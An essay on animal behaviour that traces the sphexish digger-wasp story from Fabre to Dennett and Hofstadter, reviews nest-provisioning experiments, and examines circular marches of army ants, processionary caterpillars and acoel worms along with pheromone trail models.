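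The wasp normally cares for a nest in three phases. First, she digs it, brings one caterpillar and lays an egg. After a later visit without prey, she often brings one to three more caterpillars. After another visit without prey, she brings a larger batch, usually three to seven, and seals the nest for good.

When Baerends changed the contents just before a visit without prey, the wasp's behaviour changed to suit:

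- If he took the larva away or put an egg in its place, she brought no more food.
- If he replaced an egg with a larva, she sometimes began feeding unusually early. A young larva led to the second phase, while an older one made her skip straight to the third.
- If he removed the stored caterpillars, she often brought more in total than he had ever seen a wasp bring to an undisturbed nest. If he added caterpillars, she often stopped early.
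- If he put in a cocoon, or a larva that was spinning one, she sealed the nest permanently.

The article does not give the number of wasps or trials, but adding and removing food had opposite effects, which would be hard to explain as a general reaction to disturbance. A single visit determined how much the wasp would do in the next phase. Adriaanse and Baerends admitted they had no idea how this worked.

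### Remembering nests and deciding when to check

*Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (Field, Savill and Foster, 2025) describes a similar system on a heath in Surrey. A female could remember the locations of up to nine nests at once, each with one offspring in it. The University of Exeter reports that only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest, even though hundreds of nests were mixed together in fairly featureless sand.

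Mothers generally fed their young in order of age. If a larva died, the mother laid a new egg in that nest and moved it to the end of the feeding order. Mothers made more mistakes in the order when they had more offspring or when a death had changed the sequence. The 1.5 per cent figure counts only deliveries to another female's nest, so it excludes these mistakes.

The biologists also swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one in some nests. The mothers waited longer before feeding those offspring and used the time to start others. The university's announcement quotes Field as saying that wasps remember what they fed their young. The paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, more carefully attributes the delay to mothers checking the offspring's needs again rather than remembering the size of the first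 caterpillar.

According to the abstract, mothers relied on memory when another look would have exposed the offspring to parasites, and checked again when the risk was lower. This fits Rosenheim's observation that parasites get in while nests are open. The wasps seem to look inside when doing so is worth the risk.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, examined what an inspection changes by offering paralysed caterpillars to heath sand-wasps in Dorset at the start and end of four phases of the nesting cycle. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar, but 21 of 25 took it just after one, often less than a minute later.

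| Phase | Accepted at the start | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Digging a new nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying an egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

The paper reports 50 inspection trials in its text but 59 in a figure caption. The correct number is almost certainly 50, because it matches the two groups of 25 and the overall total of 277. The caption probably repeats the 59 from the food-bringing phase.

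Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a wasp accepts prey depends on what she learns during the inspection. Their result fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because acceptance also rose sharply when a wasp finished digging a new nest, which held no larva to learn about. Perhaps a wasp will accept a caterpillar whenever she has just prepared a nest for one. Baerends's swaps are better evidence because he changed the nest's contents. A similar test of prey acceptance would compare wasps that had just seen a healthy larva with wasps that had just seen a dead one.

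The team also measured gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps, four of them inspecting and ten in each of three other groups. Most of the 1,796 differences between phases came from comparisons involving the inspecting wasps. An unusually large share of the genes that were more active in these wasps were linked to learning, memory and other functions of nerve cells. But with only four inspecting wasps, anything else they happened to share, such as the conditions on the day of capture, could have produced part of the pattern.

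Timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Oi and colleagues note that even the fastest genes of this kind take about 5 to 15 minutes to respond. If an inspection lasts less than a minute, many of the differences may have been there before the wasp went in, so they could show that it was about to inspect rather than that it had just learned something.

### Whether flexible feeding makes the entry flexible

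Keijzer argues that the cricket test concerns a very small part of what digger wasps do, and that later discoveries far outweigh it. Brockmann likewise found that great golden diggers varied where they hunted, what they caught and how they got it into the cell. This is a convincing reply to the claim that wasps are rigid in everything they do, but it does not show that a wasp is flexible when she leaves her prey at the entrance and goes in alone. Baerends altered the nests of the same species that he and Teschner could make repeat the routine twenty times.

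When Baerends changed a nest's contents before the wasp arrived with a caterpillar, rather than before a visit without one, she usually carried on as if nothing had changed. One wasp brought four caterpillars in succession to a nest with no larva, then sealed it for good, although the experimenters had removed each caterpillar after she delivered it. She had entered the empty chamber every time, but finding it empty would have stopped her only if she had come without prey.

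The first delivery to a new nest was an exception. If Baerends had put a strange caterpillar in the chamber, with or without an egg on it, the wasp removed it before pulling in her own. If she found a larva there, she put off laying her egg and fed the larva first. So the wasp does respond to what is in the nest when she brings the first prey. Keijzer does not say whether Baerends did the cricket test on first or later deliveries, which matters if her entry serves as a check only on the first.

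Not all wasps adjust their feeding in this way. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a paper on how insect societies began, describes a non-social wasp whose mothers seemed to provide a fixed amount of food without checking how much was already there.

An experimenter could find out whether the entry itself is flexible by varying the state of the burrow during the cricket test. Some wasps would find the tunnel clear on every round, while others would find fresh sand or signs of an intruder. If wasps go in to check the tunnel, those that find it clear should stop going in sooner. If they go in only because prey is lying at the entrance, the state of the tunnel should make no difference. A wasp that needs to turn round underground might keep going in however clear the tunnel was, so the test would work best on a species that turns above ground,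 such as the one Baerends studied.

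## How the wasp story became an argument about minds

Most philosophers and cognitive scientists know the cricket test from one paragraph in a popular book by an American engineer. In that paragraph, the wasp never breaks out of her routine. Keijzer traced this version back to Fabre and found that successive writers had gradually left out the evidence against it as they retold the story.

### From Fabre to Wooldridge

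The first detail lost in retellings was Fabre's second colony, where the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after a few rounds. The evolutionary biologist George Romanes left it out in 1886, and so did the Peckhams in 1898, although it would have supported their view that wasps vary. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan also left it out in 1900, but he reported the Peckhams' test of their own wasp. In the late 1920s, psychology books still cited Fabre and the Peckhams as opponents in an open dispute.

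H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells also gave both results in *The Science of Life* (1931), a huge survey of biology for general readers. They described how Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cogwheels, each starting the next. In the same paragraph, they added that the Peckhams' American wasp "was not quite so automatic" and eventually dragged her prey in.

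Dean Wooldridge, who co-founded an aerospace company before taking up science writing, retold the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He did not say where he had found it, but he listed *The Science of Life* among the general references for the chapter, and some of his phrases match it almost word for word, so Keijzer's inference that he took the story from there is strong. Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name. Without the name, readers could not easily check the story, and few of the engineers and brain researchers who read him would have known the literature on wasps.

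Wooldridge also made smaller changes. Wells and his co-authors wrote that the wasp goes inside "apparently to see that all is well". Wooldridge dropped "apparently" and called the trip an inspection, so a guess about its purpose became part of the description. They wrote that Fabre's wasp "never thought" of pulling the cricket straight in, but Wooldridge wrote "never thinks", which turned a report about one wasp into a statement about all of them. He also wrote that the wasp stores one cricket for several eggs, when Fabre's species stores several crickets for one egg.

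Wooldridge added a comparison with computers. He thought a computer scientist would recognise the wasp's routine as a set of subroutines, stored blocks of instructions that a program runs whenever its input meets certain conditions. On this account, a cricket at the entrance triggers the inspection subroutine, however often the wasp has already inspected the burrow. Wooldridge went on to argue that such mechanical processes could produce intelligence, including human intelligence.

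The comparison would still hold if the loop ended, because a programmer could easily add a counter that makes the program drag the cricket in after four failures. The Peckhams' wasp is therefore evidence against one very simple program, but not against the idea that wasps are mechanisms. Wooldridge could have included her without giving up his argument, though the story would have been less striking.

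### Dennett, Hofstadter and later retellings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's paragraph in 1973, as an example of a mechanistic explanation that makes no use of beliefs and desires. He quoted it in full again in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he no longer quoted it, but remarked in passing that insects' routines are "relatively rigid and tropistic (or sphexish …)". "Tropistic" here means automatically triggered by a stimulus.

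Hofstadter brought the story to a wider public in 1982, in his column in *Scientific American*. He cited a different book by Wooldridge, *Mechanical Man* (1968), but the passage is the same apart from three minor changes, so his reference and Dennett's lead to the same account.

Later writers made the claim stronger. In 1999 Achim Stephan wrote of these wasps that "there is no learning". The Peckhams' wasp counts against this, since she changed her behaviour within each session. In 2003 Matthew Elton wrote that an experimenter can catch out "all Sphex wasps", which Fabre's second colony contradicts.

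Writers also attributed details to the wrong wasp or author. *Sphexishness and Capability* (von Bülow, 2004) tells the story about the great golden digger, but the forty repetitions came from the Yellow-winged Sphex. The great golden digger is the species in which the Peckhams and Brockmann saw wasps break out of the repetition. *Talk by Fred Keijzer, PhD*, an announcement of a later lecture on the story's history, credits Dennett with introducing the notion of sphexishness, but Hofstadter introduced it.

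### What "sphexish" means

Hofstadter begins *Sphex* by asking what kinds of objects have concepts stored inside them. After quoting Wooldridge, he names the wasp's quality "sphexishness" and its opposite "antisphexishness". Elsewhere in the column, as von Bülow quotes it, he describes antisphexishness as "a general sensitivity to patterns" and an ability to "break out of loops of all sorts".

Hofstadter then proposes that consciousness is simply antisphexishness "to the highest possible degree". The wasp's behaviour strikes him as "supremely unconscious" and the opposite of what people feel themselves to be, so he identifies consciousness with the ability the wasp seems to lack.

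This is a proposal more than an argument, and some cases don't fit it well. Von Bülow counts compulsions as extreme examples of sphexishness, yet someone washing their hands for the tenth time may be painfully conscious of doing so. Conversely, a program that records its own states and stops when one recurs can break out of a loop, but few people would call it conscious. Hofstadter could reply that he meant a general ability, which the hand-washer still has in the rest of life and the program never had. He would still need to argue that this ability is consciousness, rather than something that usually accompanies it.

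The contrast is much older than the word. In *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* (1986), Smith finds it in René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*. Descartes held that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is useful in every kind of situation. He therefore concluded that an animal that outdoes people at one task but fails at others is working mechanically. In Smith's reading, Descartes was claiming that people are antisphexish.

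Smith adds that sphexish behaviour is non-rational rather than irrational. A person who acts irrationally has poor reasons, but a sphexish animal only seems to have reasons. He says that an observer of the cricket test first thinks the wasp prudent, then stupidly over-cautious, and after a few dozen rounds stops judging her as a rational agent.

The number of rounds may explain why the observer's opinion changes, but it is a poor guide to how the wasp works. If she has no reason for going in on the fortieth round because a fixed rule sends her, then she had no reason on the first, when the same rule sent her. If she stops repeating the routine on the fifth, she may be following a slightly longer rule.

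### Degrees of sphexishness, and what noticing a loop requires

Smith's distinction seems to make sphexishness all-or-nothing, though he concedes that the line between irrational and non-rational behaviour is not sharp. Hofstadter's definition refers to degrees. In a later book, *I Am a Strange Loop*, he put consciousness on a scale measured in "hunekers". According to Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a mosquito has a tiny fraction of a huneker, an average person has 100 and Mahatma Gandhi might have had 200. Physics World's review of the book, *going loopy over consciousness*, criticises his arguments for his analogies as "sometimes compelling but often absent".

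Von Bülow's definitions are easier to apply to the wasps. An animal is "practically capable" of an action in a given type of situation if it would perform the action in at least some of a representative set of such situations. The action is "practically easy" if the animal would perform it in most of them. The Peckhams' wasp dragged her grasshopper straight in on about three rounds out of eighteen, so she was capable of it but found it difficult. Fabre's most persistent wasp never did so in forty rounds. On this measure, the two wasps might differ only in degree.

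Von Bülow also points out that repetition is not always a mistake. People breathe constantly and go to bed most nights, and they should break these patterns only in special circumstances, such as under water. A loop is sphexish only if it works against the animal. Whether the wasp's loop works against her depends partly on what she gains by going in, which biologists have not settled.

Von Bülow shows what the wasp in the story would need to escape the loop by describing her as a simple automaton, whose internal state determines what she does next. Whenever she puts the cricket at the entrance, she enters a state that makes her inspect the burrow. She lacks a version of that state that records an earlier inspection. With it, she would pull the cricket in as soon as she had brought it back. But she would do so the first time the cricket was moved, before there was any repetition to notice.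 She would also have to erase the record before her next hunting trip, or she would skip the inspection when it might be useful.

To notice the repetition, the wasp would also have to remember something about several rounds, treat them as the same although the cricket never lies in quite the same place, and change what she does. A counter that adds one after every failure does all of this in a crude way. But an animal with such a counter could still be stuck in a larger loop. The Peckhams' wasp began each day with the full routine, and to escape that pattern she would have had to notice that the days were alike.

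No machine can detect every possible loop. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Smith notes that Hofstadter discussed this result, known as the halting problem, in connection with sphexishness. If people are machines too, they have the same limit, and their antisphexishness would also be a matter of degree.

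So a wasp that stops repeating her inspection in the cricket test may not have noticed anything. A record of the last inspection, a counter or chance could produce the same behaviour. A long run of repetitions doesn't prove that she noticed nothing either, since she might register each failure but have no other action available.

### The worry about free will

Dennett used the wasp in *Elbow Room* to describe a fear people have about themselves. The wasp seems thoughtful until somebody moves her cricket. The fear is that a clever enough experimenter could do something similar to a person and reveal that the person's apparent reasoning is also just a triggered routine. Danny Reviews' *Elbow Room* summarises the book's basic thesis as the claim that bogeymen have caused most of the fuss about free will, so Dennett raises the fear in order to examine it.

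The fear combines the worry that a mechanism produces everything we do with the worry that we don't respond when our situation gives us a reason to act differently. Dennett was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will could exist in a fully deterministic world (Williams and Barwich, 2025, *Science as Intuition Pump*). For a compatibilist, only the second worry is serious. The popular story makes it easy to confuse the two, because its wasp is both mechanical and unresponsive.

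Smith finds an argument in *Elbow Room* that would connect the two worries, and sets it out in five steps:

1. Avoiding sphexishness requires responding to semantic features, that is, to what things mean.
2. Physical systems can respond only to syntactic features, that is, to structure or form.
3. Syntax does not determine semantics.
4. Human minds are physical systems.
5. Therefore, human minds cannot avoid sphexishness.

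Smith objects that "syntax" and "semantics" probably change meaning during the argument. The third step is a truism about language, where the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts. But the first two steps are not about language, and they use "semantic" to mean something like "evidential" and "syntactic" to mean something like "physical". With those meanings, the third step is doubtful, because physical facts seem to determine that smoke is a sign of fire.

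Smith also rejects Dennett's earlier claim that "any behavior controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic". He argues that a person can meet only a finite number of situations in a lifetime, so a finite mechanism could in principle have a suitable response to every one. To show that the number is finite, he multiplies the nanoseconds in the longest human life by the cubic ångströms within thirty parsecs of the Earth, and then by the physical states each of these regions could be in.

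No brain could hold that many separate responses, and Smith accepts that Dennett would have done better to write about physically or biologically feasible mechanisms. A feasible brain would probably still fail in some situations. But that is a much weaker conclusion than the one people fear, that their ordinary choices are already like the wasp's trips underground.

The philosopher Richard Double took up the same worry in "Fear of Sphexishness", a 1988 article in the journal *Analysis*. Keijzer lists it among the many philosophical works that include the wasp story.

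Von Bülow is more interested in how people really are sphexish. He imagines Otto, who loves Anna but repeatedly fails to phone her and tell her so. Otto can use a phone and say the words, and he would find the call easy if he saw his situation differently, for example if he believed she already loved him. Von Bülow calls such an act "technically easy", even when it is practically difficult. He finds human sphexishness puzzling because people are technically capable of learning from their mistakes but still repeat them. He calls the sphexishness of simple organisms "boring" because he thinks they lack this capability. The wasps that broke out of the routine after a few failures cast some doubt on that contrast, unless they did so by chance.

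### Why the story lasted

Ignorance of the research explains part of the story's success. In 2013, the year Keijzer's paper appeared in print, *Wasps on Autopilot* retold Wooldridge's version for readers of *Philosophy Now*. Its author, Merow, wrote that she knew of no evidence against the story, but she questioned whether anyone could tell what a wasp is thinking. She suggested that the wasp might go back in because an enemy could have entered the burrow while it was fetching the cricket. This is close to Teschner's suggestion about parasites, though Merow mentioned none of the research on wasps.

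But some writers knew about the contrary results and used the story anyway, so Keijzer asks why it appeals to people. His first explanation is that it suits both sides of an old dispute about the mind. Fabre, whom Keijzer counts as a dualist, could use the wasp to argue that instinct is quite different from the human mind. Wooldridge and Dennett could use her to argue that a mechanism can look intelligent, and then extend the point to people. Neither side had much reason to question the facts.

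Keijzer documents these opposite uses with quotations and references, but it is a conjecture that they kept the story in circulation. Testing it would mean checking whether animal anecdotes that were useful to only one side fell out of use sooner.

His second explanation is that the story triggers an automatic human tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents. Psychologists have found that simple visual displays can give people the impression that something is alive. Barrett and Johnson reported in 2003 that displays that usually had this effect lost it when viewers could start them at will. In the wasp story the experimenter also seems to have complete control, and Keijzer suggests this is why the wasp suddenly looks like a mere mechanism.

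The experiments are evidence about perception, but applying them to the story is speculative. Barrett and Johnson's viewers controlled the display themselves, whereas someone who reads about the wasp controls nothing. Keijzer acknowledges many differences and presents the idea as still to be shown. One way to test it would be to give some readers a version in which an experimenter moves the cricket forty times, and others one in which it rolls down a slope forty times. If control matters, the first group should be less inclined to see the wasp as an agent. If both groups react alike, repetition alone is probably enough to make the wasp seem less like an agent.

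### Whether the wasp is only an illustration

The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp in 2007 to illustrate the difference between cognitive and noncognitive information. They knew of the Peckhams' result, and in a footnote they cited an earlier book in which Keijzer had criticised the story. They wrote that even if the example failed, "the general idea is clear enough". Keijzer answers that a theory of cognition should deal with what researchers find in nature, instead of looking for examples that fit it.

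Newen and Bartels have a point about the concept. "Sphexish" describes a possible kind of behaviour, so an invented wasp could explain the word just as well as a real one. Hofstadter's proposal about consciousness and the fear in *Elbow Room* depend only on the possibility that behaviour can look thoughtful and turn out to be a fixed routine, not on every wasp being sphexish. Fabre's first colony is close to a real example of such behaviour.

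The reply does not help anyone who makes a claim about insects. Elton's statement about all *Sphex* wasps is false whether or not the concept is useful, and Dennett's remark that insect routines are relatively rigid needs evidence from real insects, not an invented one. Wooldridge's paragraph provides very little evidence, because it is based on one wasp and leaves out others of the same species that behaved differently.

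Dennett's own methods make the reply harder to accept. He called vivid thought experiments "intuition pumps", and in *Intuition Pumps* he says that the great works of philosophy have been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". But he also recommended what *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* describes as "turning the knobs", or changing details of a story to see whether the intuition survives. If the forty rounds become four, after which the wasp drags her cricket in, she no longer seems so obviously mindless. Yet a counter could have produced that behaviour, so she might be just as mechanical as before. The intuition seems to depend on how long she repeats herself, which is the detail that varied most between real wasps.

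Williams and Barwich argue that Dennett wanted philosophers to revise their concepts and intuitions in light of current science. By that standard, he should have revised the wasp example once he knew that many wasps break out of the routine.

How much damage the story did is harder to judge. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer call the popular version a caricature and argue that it gave cognitive scientists their classic justification for ignoring simple organisms. They also blame Descartes and Christian and Jewish theology for the field's focus on humans. Given such broad causes, cognitive scientists might well have neglected insects even if Wooldridge had kept the Peckhams' wasp in his book.

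## Circular marches observed in army ants and other animals

There are few first-hand accounts of ant mills, in which army ants march in a circle, and in one of the fullest the observer watched the survivors walk away. The popular account, like the popular wasp story, is more definite than these observations. In a typical version, from Discover Wildlife, many hundreds of army ants lose contact with the main column, double back on themselves and follow their own circular path until they die of exhaustion. This is why people often call the circle a "death spiral".

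Trail following normally serves army ants well. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16* describes a colony of *Eciton burchellii*, one of the best-known species, as having 150,000 to 700,000 workers and a single queen. The colony camps in a "bivouac", a mass of workers clinging to one another, and sends out a raiding column at dawn. No ant leads the column. Workers at the front advance a few centimetres, laying small amounts of trail pheromone, then turn back into the crowd and others replace them. For two to three weeks at a time, the colony also moves to a new camp at the end of each day, and the workers carry the larvae along the scented trails.

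### Beebe's column in British Guiana

The American naturalist William Beebe described a mill about 370 metres in circumference in a 1921 book. Army ants had camped beside an outhouse at his research station in British Guiana, now Guyana, and he and his companions killed about three-quarters of them with chemicals. Late that night, the survivors were wandering near the old camp in no particular direction.

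At six the next morning, Beebe found a broad column moving quickly towards the river. He traced it back under the servants' quarters and through two clumps of bamboo to the outhouse. Then he followed it forward, across the sand, through dense undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light jungle, and arrived at the outhouse again. He checked repeatedly before he believed that the two ends met, on a fallen log a few feet from the old camp.

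The poisoning makes this march poor evidence of what an undisturbed colony does. The ants had lost their camp and most of their nestmates the day before, and the chemicals may have affected the survivors or the trails around the outhouse.

Beebe's account also differs from the popular version, in which a party of foragers gets lost. Most of his ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as army ants do when they move camp, so the column was probably what remained of the colony, looking for a new home. Such a move usually ends by midnight, but this one was still going at dawn.

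The 370-metre loop turned by only about one degree per metre on average, so someone standing beside it would have seen an ordinary column of ants, six abreast in many places, rather than the tight, spinning disc that people now call an ant mill. They would have had to walk the whole route to discover that it was closed.

Beebe wrote that an ant would need about two and a half hours for one circuit, which implies a speed of roughly 4 centimetres a second. But he also timed ants carrying loads at 2 to 2¾ inches (about 5 to 7 centimetres) a second, and at those speeds a circuit would take an hour and a half to two hours. He seems to have calculated the circuit time rather than followed an ant all the way round, so he may have miscalculated, unless he was allowing for stops.

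Around noon on the first day, heavy rain fell for an hour and the column almost disappeared, but it closed up again when the sun came out. The ants were still marching at midnight. By the second morning, many had dropped their loads and the column had slowed noticeably. Beebe guessed that an ant had by then gone round perhaps fifteen times, a distance of about 5.5 kilometres. Depending on which of his speeds is right, fifteen circuits would take between 22 and 38 hours. He did not record when the march ended.

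Beebe also found several kinds of beetle, a tiny parasitic wasp and some small flies circling in the column, all of them species that live among army ants. One fat beetle stopped every few feet and let the ants run over it before setting off again.

Eventually only a thin single line of ants was left. One ant strayed from the circle along the beach. This confused the ants behind it, and several followed its scent instead of the old trail. The rest gradually went the same way, down the beach and into the jungle. Beebe did not know whether they later died or re-formed as a colony, and he did not report seeing a queen among them.

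### Wheeler's captive ants and Schneirla's case in Panama

An ant mill seen in the laboratory of the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler probably predates the one described by Beebe, who is often credited with the first description. *The Female Of Eciton Sumichrasti Norton* (Wheeler, 1900) contains notes on the habits of army ants from Texas. Wheeler's mill involved another species, *Eciton schmitti*, and probably dates from the same period, two decades before Beebe's book. Beebe may have been the first to describe a mill outdoors.

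A laboratory case is evidence that army ants can march in a circle, but not that they often do so in a forest. Captive ants have no distant camp or raiding front to go to, and the shape of their container limits where they can walk.

T. C. Schneirla, an American psychologist who studied army ants for nearly his whole career, discussed Wheeler's case alongside one from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. In *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944), he analysed a mill that *Labidus praedator* (then called *Eciton praedator*), another common species that raids in broad swarms, had formed in the open. He considered how the mill had probably started and why the column persisted, and compared it with the circular processions of caterpillars and the mills of schooling fish.

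### Whether the ants march until they die

The claim that the ants always die has passed through several sources. The New Statesman quotes a biologist who read about mills as a graduate student, in a French edition of a popular book by the ant specialists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson. The biologist writes that foragers cut off from the raiding column run in a densely packed circle "until they all die from exhaustion". He cites Schneirla's 1944 paper for how the group gets cut off, but a 1971 work for the deaths. The magazine uses the ants as a metaphor for the Reddit users who tried to identify the Boston bombers.

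Beebe's account refutes the claim that ants caught in a mill always die, because some of the ants he watched left the circle alive. It does not show that mills are harmless. He described the last marchers as half dead, and by then the column had shrunk to a fraction of its original width. He did not count bodies, so the missing ants could have died on the route, dropped out to rest or wandered off unnoticed.

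Workers caught in a mill are also cut off from their colony. Without its queen, camp or prey, they might soon die even if they were not circling, so even a reliable count of dead ants would not measure how many deaths the circling caused. A fair test would compare ants caught in a mill with an equally large group that had lost the colony but was not circling. If both groups died at the same rate, the deaths would be due to separation rather than circling.

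### Fabre's caterpillars on the rim of a vase

The most detailed record of a circular march is of pine processionary caterpillars, in Fabre's *The Life of the Caterpillar* (1916). These caterpillars walk in single file, head to tail, each adding a thread of silk to the path. They feed at night and follow the silk back to the nest. The leader explores by swinging its head from side to side, but is otherwise no different from the rest. When Fabre removed a leader, the next in line took over.

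Fabre first tried to make a circle by picking up the silk behind a procession and laying it in front. This failed because the silk broke or the caterpillars curled up, and the leader refused the cut end and turned aside.

Fabre found a better method by chance. At about noon on 30 January 1896, a troop of caterpillars in his greenhouse climbed a large palm vase and began to march along its rim, which was 1.35 metres round. Within a quarter of an hour, the leader had returned to its starting point and the circle had closed. Fabre brushed away the caterpillars still climbing up and rubbed off every silk thread that led down from the rim, since these might have led the marchers out of the circle.

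He expected them to give up after an hour or two, but they were still circling that evening, when caterpillars from the other nests came out to feed on pine branches nearby. During the frosts that followed, those caterpillars stayed in their nests while the ones on the rim huddled together in the open.

The ring broke many times in the next few days, but it kept closing again:

- After one freezing night, the caterpillars woke in two heaps and formed two files, each with its own leader. The files soon met and became one circle.
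- After another, seven caterpillars climbed down inside the vase and up the palm. They found nothing they could eat, followed their own silk back to the rim and rejoined the procession.
- The next day, half the troop found the silk those seven had left and made the same trip. They were back in the circle by the afternoon.
- On 4 February, a warm day, five caterpillars went over the outer edge and halfway down the vase. A bunch of pine needles lay less than nine inches from its foot, but they climbed up again.

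The last of these attempts left silk on the outside of the vase. Two days later, on the eighth day of the experiment, the caterpillars followed it down, some alone and some in short lines. By sunset they were all back in the nest, and Fabre reported no deaths.

Fabre's total of 335 circuits is an estimate. He assumed that the caterpillars had walked for half of the seven days, or 84 hours, at his measured average of 9 centimetres a minute. That gives 453 metres, which he divided by the length of the rim. If they had rested for two-thirds of the time, the total would be about 224 circuits. The seven-day duration is more reliable because he visited the caterpillars every day.

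Fabre considered whether the caterpillars stayed up because the descent was difficult. He rejected this because their track dipped under the ledge at one point and came up again some eight inches further on, so every caterpillar walked upside down on each circuit without trouble. His answer is good but incomplete, since nearly all of that walking was on silk already in place. But the caterpillar that first laid the track must have made the dip without a thread to follow, so at least one could walk upside down without existing silk.

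Fabre concluded that the caterpillars lacked any glimmer of reason and learned nothing from hundreds of circuits. His own account supports the claim that they learned nothing. The troop escaped because cold and fatigue had scattered a few caterpillars, whose silk the others later followed, and nothing indicates that any of them had recognised the circle. The same rule of following silk kept them on the rim and later brought them home, once some of the silk led down.

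### Fish and worms that circle

Circular mills may be useful to other animals. Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018), in *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, regard fish mills as adaptive because fish always move, and army ant mills as probably maladaptive. They presumably reason that a school that cannot stop can stay together in one place by turning. Fish also leave no lasting trail in the water and can respond only to the others around them, so there is no trail to hold a mill in place once fish begin to leave.

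The worm in the paper's title is *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, which lives on Atlantic beaches and gets its food from algae inside its body. The algae need light, so between April and September the worms come up into shallow pools when the tide goes out, where they form dense films under a layer of mucus. In earlier laboratory work, small numbers of worms swam side by side in the same direction, and larger numbers formed circular mills. Some scientists doubted that this happened outside a Petri dish.

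Sendova-Franks and colleagues marked ten boulders on a beach in Guernsey and photographed the worms around them once a day for five days in June 2017. They saw two mills during these surveys and found two more by chance. The mills were 2 to 3 centimetres across, in water about 5 millimetres deep. Every pool was wider than the mill in it, so the edge of the pool had not forced the worms into a circle. One of the four was a pair of mills side by side, turning in opposite directions.

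The biologists suggest that worms joining a mill at the outside push those already there towards the middle, until the centre is so crowded that it stops moving and a film can form. They report that smaller mills had empty centres and larger ones had full centres, as this idea predicts. However, they filmed only three of the four mills, and a crowded mill might fill up whether or not crowding benefited the worms.

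Sendova-Franks and colleagues also argue that mills are frequent and therefore more likely to be adaptive. But two sightings in about fifty boulder surveys is not obviously frequent, and a harmful side effect can be common too. The argument would be stronger if films formed faster, or caught more light, where the worms had milled first. The researchers accept that the benefit still has to be demonstrated, and want to know whether a mill can also move the worms to a new spot.

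Circling does not by itself show that a rule has failed. It may help a worm that needs to be in a crowd to join one, but ants carrying larvae to a new camp achieve nothing by circling, because the camp is somewhere else.

### How rare ant mills are

Schneirla called his case "unique", and few people were better placed to judge. He did most of his research on Barro Colorado, where, according to AntWiki, about fifty *Eciton burchellii* colonies live on roughly 17 square kilometres at any one time. *Labidus praedator* is also common there. If mills happened often, he should have seen many.

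Mills could be rare for any one colony and still form regularly in a forest, even if an observer saw only one in years of work. Schneirla's days in the field and the true rate are both unknown, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an observer watches one colony a day for 1,000 days, and each colony forms a mill on one day in 250. The observer would expect to see four mills, but would see one or none about 9 per cent of the time. With fifty colonies on the island, a new mill would form somewhere about every five days, and the observer would miss nearly all of them.

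People are also more likely to discover mills near buildings. Beebe's column ran past an outhouse and under the servants' quarters. Anyone who saw a similar loop deep in the forest would probably have taken it for an ordinary column, unless they had followed it all the way round.

Duration matters even more, because at any given moment an observer is 144 times as likely to come across a mill that lasts a day as one that lasts ten minutes, if both kinds form equally often. Ants could therefore regularly enter and leave small circles, and the published cases would still be mostly long marches, in which ants are most likely to die.

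## How trail following closes into a circle and what breaks it

An army ant on a trail compares the scent at the tips of its two antennae and turns towards the stronger side. It also adds pheromone as it walks, so the ants behind it find a stronger trail. This is positive feedback, a process whose result strengthens its own cause, and it helps hold very large raids together. *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2003) reports that a colony of *Eciton burchellii* has up to 200,000 foragers and raids along columns more than 100 metres long. The same feedback can keep ants walking in a circle after they have lost their colony.

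### Trails that grow without food

In many ant species, foragers returning from food recruit others to the trail, so a path that leads nowhere attracts little traffic and fades. Army ants can't wait for a successful forager, because they never forage alone (Borowiec, 2019, *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*). The front of a raid moves into unmarked ground, and the ants behind can follow only if those in front mark the trail as they advance. The trail therefore grows before any ant has found prey. When the front reaches a rich patch, the ants that will carry the prey home are already close behind.

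Modellers agree that outbound ants lay pheromone, but disagree about whether returning ants lay more. Couzin and Franks cite the view that they do. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2018) simulates raids with a program called AntSpace, in which an outbound ant lays 47 units of pheromone at each step and a returning ant lays 10.

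A pheromone trail also gives no direction. *Combining social and private information*, a review of ant navigation, reports that there is no behavioural evidence that the trail itself shows which way the nest lies, at least on trails without branches. Other ants work out the direction from cues they have learnt individually. An ant that relies on scent alone cannot distinguish a closed trail from one that leads somewhere.

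Deneubourg and colleagues (1989), in *The Blind Leading the Blind*, expressed the ant's choice as a formula in their model of army ant raids. An ant with *L* units of pheromone ahead on the left and *R* on the right goes left with probability

*P* = (5 + *L*)² / [(5 + *L*)² + (5 + *R*)²]

The 5 gives an unmarked side some attraction, so the ant occasionally takes it. The exponent of 2 amplifies the difference between the two sides. With 100 units on one side and none on the other, the ant takes the marked side with probability 105² / (105² + 5²), or 0.998. It has about an 80 per cent chance of doing so at 100 such forks in a row.

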